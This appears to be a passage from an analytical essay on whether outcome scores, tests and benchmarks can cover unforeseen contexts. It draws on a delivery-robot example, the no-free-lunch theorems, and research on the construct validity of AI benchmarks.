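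A person can also score an outcome without naming the context. Visitors to Picbreeder, for example, recognised good pictures of a kind nobody had described to them.

Jaeger and colleagues would answer that survival is a special case. An organism must continually rebuild itself or die, so staying alive is its own goal, whereas someone else sets a program's goal. This difference may matter to whether a machine can want anything. But the firm needs a score that separates good controllers from bad ones, and it has no reason to want a robot that chooses its own goals. Roli and colleagues themselves say that such an artificial intelligence would, by definition, not be aligned with human interests.

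Scoring outcomes instead of listing contexts still requires somebody to specify which outcomes count. A robot that parks in front of a fire exit breaks nothing and injures nobody on an ordinary day. If the firm's rule covers only damage and injury, the robot loses no points for blocking the exit, and it might even save time. A human judge could object, but only after noticing the robot and realising why its position matters. The list of outcomes is much shorter than a list of contexts, but it may still be incomplete.

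### Infinitely many cases from a finite description

A short rule can cover infinitely many cases exactly, without anyone having to list them. For example, "the output is in order and contains the same items as the input" is a complete standard for sorting any list of numbers. Similarly, water, oil and loose gravel all reduce grip, so a controller that adjusts its speed correctly at every level of grip can handle all three, along with slippery substances the firm has never heard of.

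The comparison with Lego suggests a limit to this approach. A description in terms of grip and load covers every combination of the two, but not a hazard that involves neither. For example, a hanging plastic curtain might look like a solid wall in the robot's camera images. The firm would have to add a new variable, because no values of grip or load would represent the curtain.

Roli and colleagues accept that people can always extend a description in this way. They compare their claim to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent and sufficiently powerful set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Mathematicians still use number theory, and Roli and colleagues note that the statements it cannot prove rarely matter in practice. By the same reasoning, existing descriptions may be good enough for many purposes, although people can never finish extending them.

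An incompleteness argument of this kind doesn't show how much is missing. It would be equally sound whether the contexts outside the firm's description made up a tenth of its deliveries or one in a billion. The firm would have to estimate the share from samples, as it can with kinds of delivery it hasn't yet seen.

### Learning what nobody listed

It may be possible to learn something that nobody can list in advance, but Roli and colleagues argue that programs cannot. Their example is a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving at random, the robot might hit the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it would have no reason to count this as progress, or to value it more than finding that the block can slide to the left. If the solution takes several steps and only the last one earns a reward, the robot can find it only by chance.

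This difficulty slows discovery in any search, and AlphaEvolve failed because of it on the problem where nearly every attempt got the same score. But it doesn't make discovery impossible. In both Thompson's tone detector and the "oscillator" that picked up radio signals, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm found a use for the surroundings that no designer had listed. As Roli and colleagues would point out, the designers had fixed the possible chip settings and the goal, but they hadn't defined the uses that the search found.

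Roli and colleagues could say that these uses were implicit in the set-up. They describe the categories of a neural network as "implicitly given" by its algorithm and training, and they don't count a use as new if it could already be deduced. But if everything a program finds was implicit, no success by a program could count against their argument. The argument would also no longer imply that programs will fail, since a robot could handle every new hazard it met without discovering anything in their sense.

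They consider a related objection, that their argument might not matter in practice if observers can't tell a sophisticated program from a true agent. They reply that their theory explains more about organisms, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for a biologist to adopt it, but it gives the firm no reason to expect any difference in how a robot drives.

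Roli and colleagues also say that a program's actions can't come from its own history, because its inputs determine all its outputs. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model's learned weights are such a history. The commenter writes briefly and partly to attack the journal, but identifies a gap in the argument. A trained model responds to new inputs according to what it has learned, and nobody wrote those responses down beforehand.

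### What outcome scores still depend on

A rule that scores outcomes can apply in contexts that nobody foresaw, but a candidate's score reflects only the contexts it encounters.

The bacterium has the same problem. Jaeger and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, the top of a sugar gradient doesn't always have food and may have new dangers. Trial and error has adapted the bacterium to conditions its ancestors met.

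The firm could keep scoring its robots after deployment, so that the contexts come from real deliveries. Suppose the fleet makes 10,000 deliveries a day and a new hazard arises once in a million deliveries. The firm would wait 100 days, on average, for the first case. It would then learn of the hazard without having listed it, but only after a robot had met it. In natural selection, this kind of information comes from deaths. A firm can accept learning this way if the hazard leads to a crushed parcel, but not if someone's foot is crushed.

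Roli and colleagues' argument is most persuasive when the agent itself changes the contexts. Acting on one opportunity creates others, so the list of contexts changes as the agent's abilities grow. The Gomoku program's attacking skill, for example, led to positions that earlier versions had rarely faced. The firm would need to look for new contexts before the search begins and again after each important change in behaviour.

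### The no-free-lunch theorem

A 1997 mathematical result can seem to support the pessimistic conclusion more rigorously. David Wolpert and William Macready proved that every search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems, assuming a finite set of candidates and scores and methods that never evaluate the same candidate twice. Such results are known as *no-free-lunch theorems*.

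Suppose three controllers, A, B and C, each score either 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of scores. One method always tests A and then B. Another tests A, then tests B if A scored 1 and C if A scored 0. Each method finds a controller that scores 1 within two evaluations in six of the eight cases.

The second method gains nothing by reacting to A's score, because that score carries no information about the other candidates' scores. In the four cases where A scores 0, C scores 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two. The same holds for any number of candidates, so a method that moves towards worse scores does as well on average as one that moves towards better ones.

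Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from examples. It implies that the firm could learn nothing about untested contexts from its test results if every pattern of passes and failures were equally likely. A controller that had passed a thousand tests would still fail, on average, in half of the remaining contexts.

In a warehouse, however, the patterns are not equally likely. If grip is divided into 101 levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a controller can pass or fail at each, there are 2¹⁰¹, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, possible patterns. In most of them, passes and failures are mixed haphazardly. The robot might drive safely at a grip of 0.30, crash at 0.31 and drive safely again at 0.32. If a controller that passes at one level also passes at every higher level, only 102 patterns remain. The firm can then identify the right one with seven tests, by starting near the middle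 and halving the remaining possibilities each time.

Mathematicians later showed that all methods perform equally across a set of problems exactly when the set includes, for each problem, every version with the same scores shuffled among the candidates. Physical problems don't normally form such a set, because shuffling would destroy the similarity between neighbouring levels of grip. Wolpert and Macready also found that some methods for coevolution are better than others even on average over all problems.

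The theorem still implies that, in practice, success beyond the tested cases depends on an assumption about how the world is structured. The firm chose its seven tests on the assumption that more grip is always safer, but hard braking on a very grippy rubber floor might tip over a tall load, and the tests could miss this. The theorem can't show that the relevant contexts are impossible to list, though, because it starts from a complete set of candidates and scores. Roli and colleagues deny that anyone could draw up such a set for the real world.

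### Benchmarks of general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) make a narrower argument that does not depend on what programs can do in principle. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, they object to benchmarks presented as measures of general abilities, such as understanding language or recognising objects. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum said to contain everything in the world. After touring rooms for carrots and for tall things, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

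This is a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Raji and colleagues discuss ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. GLUE's creators started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether existing systems still had room to improve. The final set didn't systematically cover the skills needed to understand a language. In one version of ImageNet, 45% of the photographs came from the United States, compared with about 1% each from China and India.

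Average accuracy across tasks can also lack a clear practical meaning, because tasks differ in how much accuracy they need. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's observation that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a wild mushroom needs at least 99%.

Raji and colleagues don't think larger benchmarks would help, just as adding rooms couldn't solve the museum's problem. The bounds from random sampling help explain why, since they require a defined population to draw from. The firm can randomly sample its deliveries because it can say what a delivery is. Nobody has defined such a population for "language understanding", so adding tasks makes a benchmark larger without making it a sample of any defined population.

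They do accept benchmarks for specific tasks in a stated setting. For broader questions they recommend other methods, including systematically designed test items, audits for particular harms, error analysis, and experiments that remove one component at a time. On this view, the firm's tests could support the claim that a controller delivers parcels reliably in the firm's warehouses, but not that it drives well in general.

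The faults of ImageNet and GLUE don't prove that every general benchmark must fail. A somewhat arbitrary set of questions could still be informative if systems that do well on it also do well on most other tasks. Researchers can measure whether they do.

### What the benchmarks measure

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the creators of language-model benchmarks justify their claims. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and used keywords to narrow these to 2,189. A language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 for detailed study.

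The reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Easily obtained data supplied all the material for 12.3% of benchmarks and part of it for another 27.0%. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. An easy source can leave out whole classes of problem. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so it won't test how a model handles large ones.

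Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the 16.0% figure doesn't mean every reported difference is noise. The review covers articles only up to 2024, and agreement between two reviewers who read the same 46 papers was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

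Later work has tested validity directly by comparing models' scores across benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 versions of recent models that had results on all twelve benchmarks of one leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore a good guide to its rank on another, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about many tasks from a few.

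Part of the pattern may reflect general progress. Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's dominant factor, since newer models tend to be better at most things. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly notes that statistical estimates of a model's "capabilities" often track its number of parameters. His alternative method separates size from capability and allows for measurement error. It predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than methods that estimate capabilities without allowing for that error.

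Zhu also tested whether four benchmarks of professional work and tool use measure something distinct, and got different results from two standard methods. The four did not form a separate factor, which suggests that they measure the same thing as the academic tests. But three factors predicted their scores slightly better than one did with the linear methods that fitted the data best, though one factor did better with methods based on decision trees.

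In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that a benchmark's label could be a poor guide to what it measured. Reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Safety benchmarks that shared a label often correlated only weakly, perhaps because their creators meant different things by it. BBQ accuracy, a widely reported measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other measures of bias. A search that used BBQ accuracy to select for fairness might therefore mostly select for reasoning.

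Even a strong correlation among existing models may not hold under selection. Among the robots a firm could buy, those that are fast on dry floors may also be the safest on wet ones, because better engineers built them. The firm could then rank the robots fairly well by dry-floor speed. But if it evolved a controller for dry-floor speed alone, competition for computing time could break the link between speed and safety.
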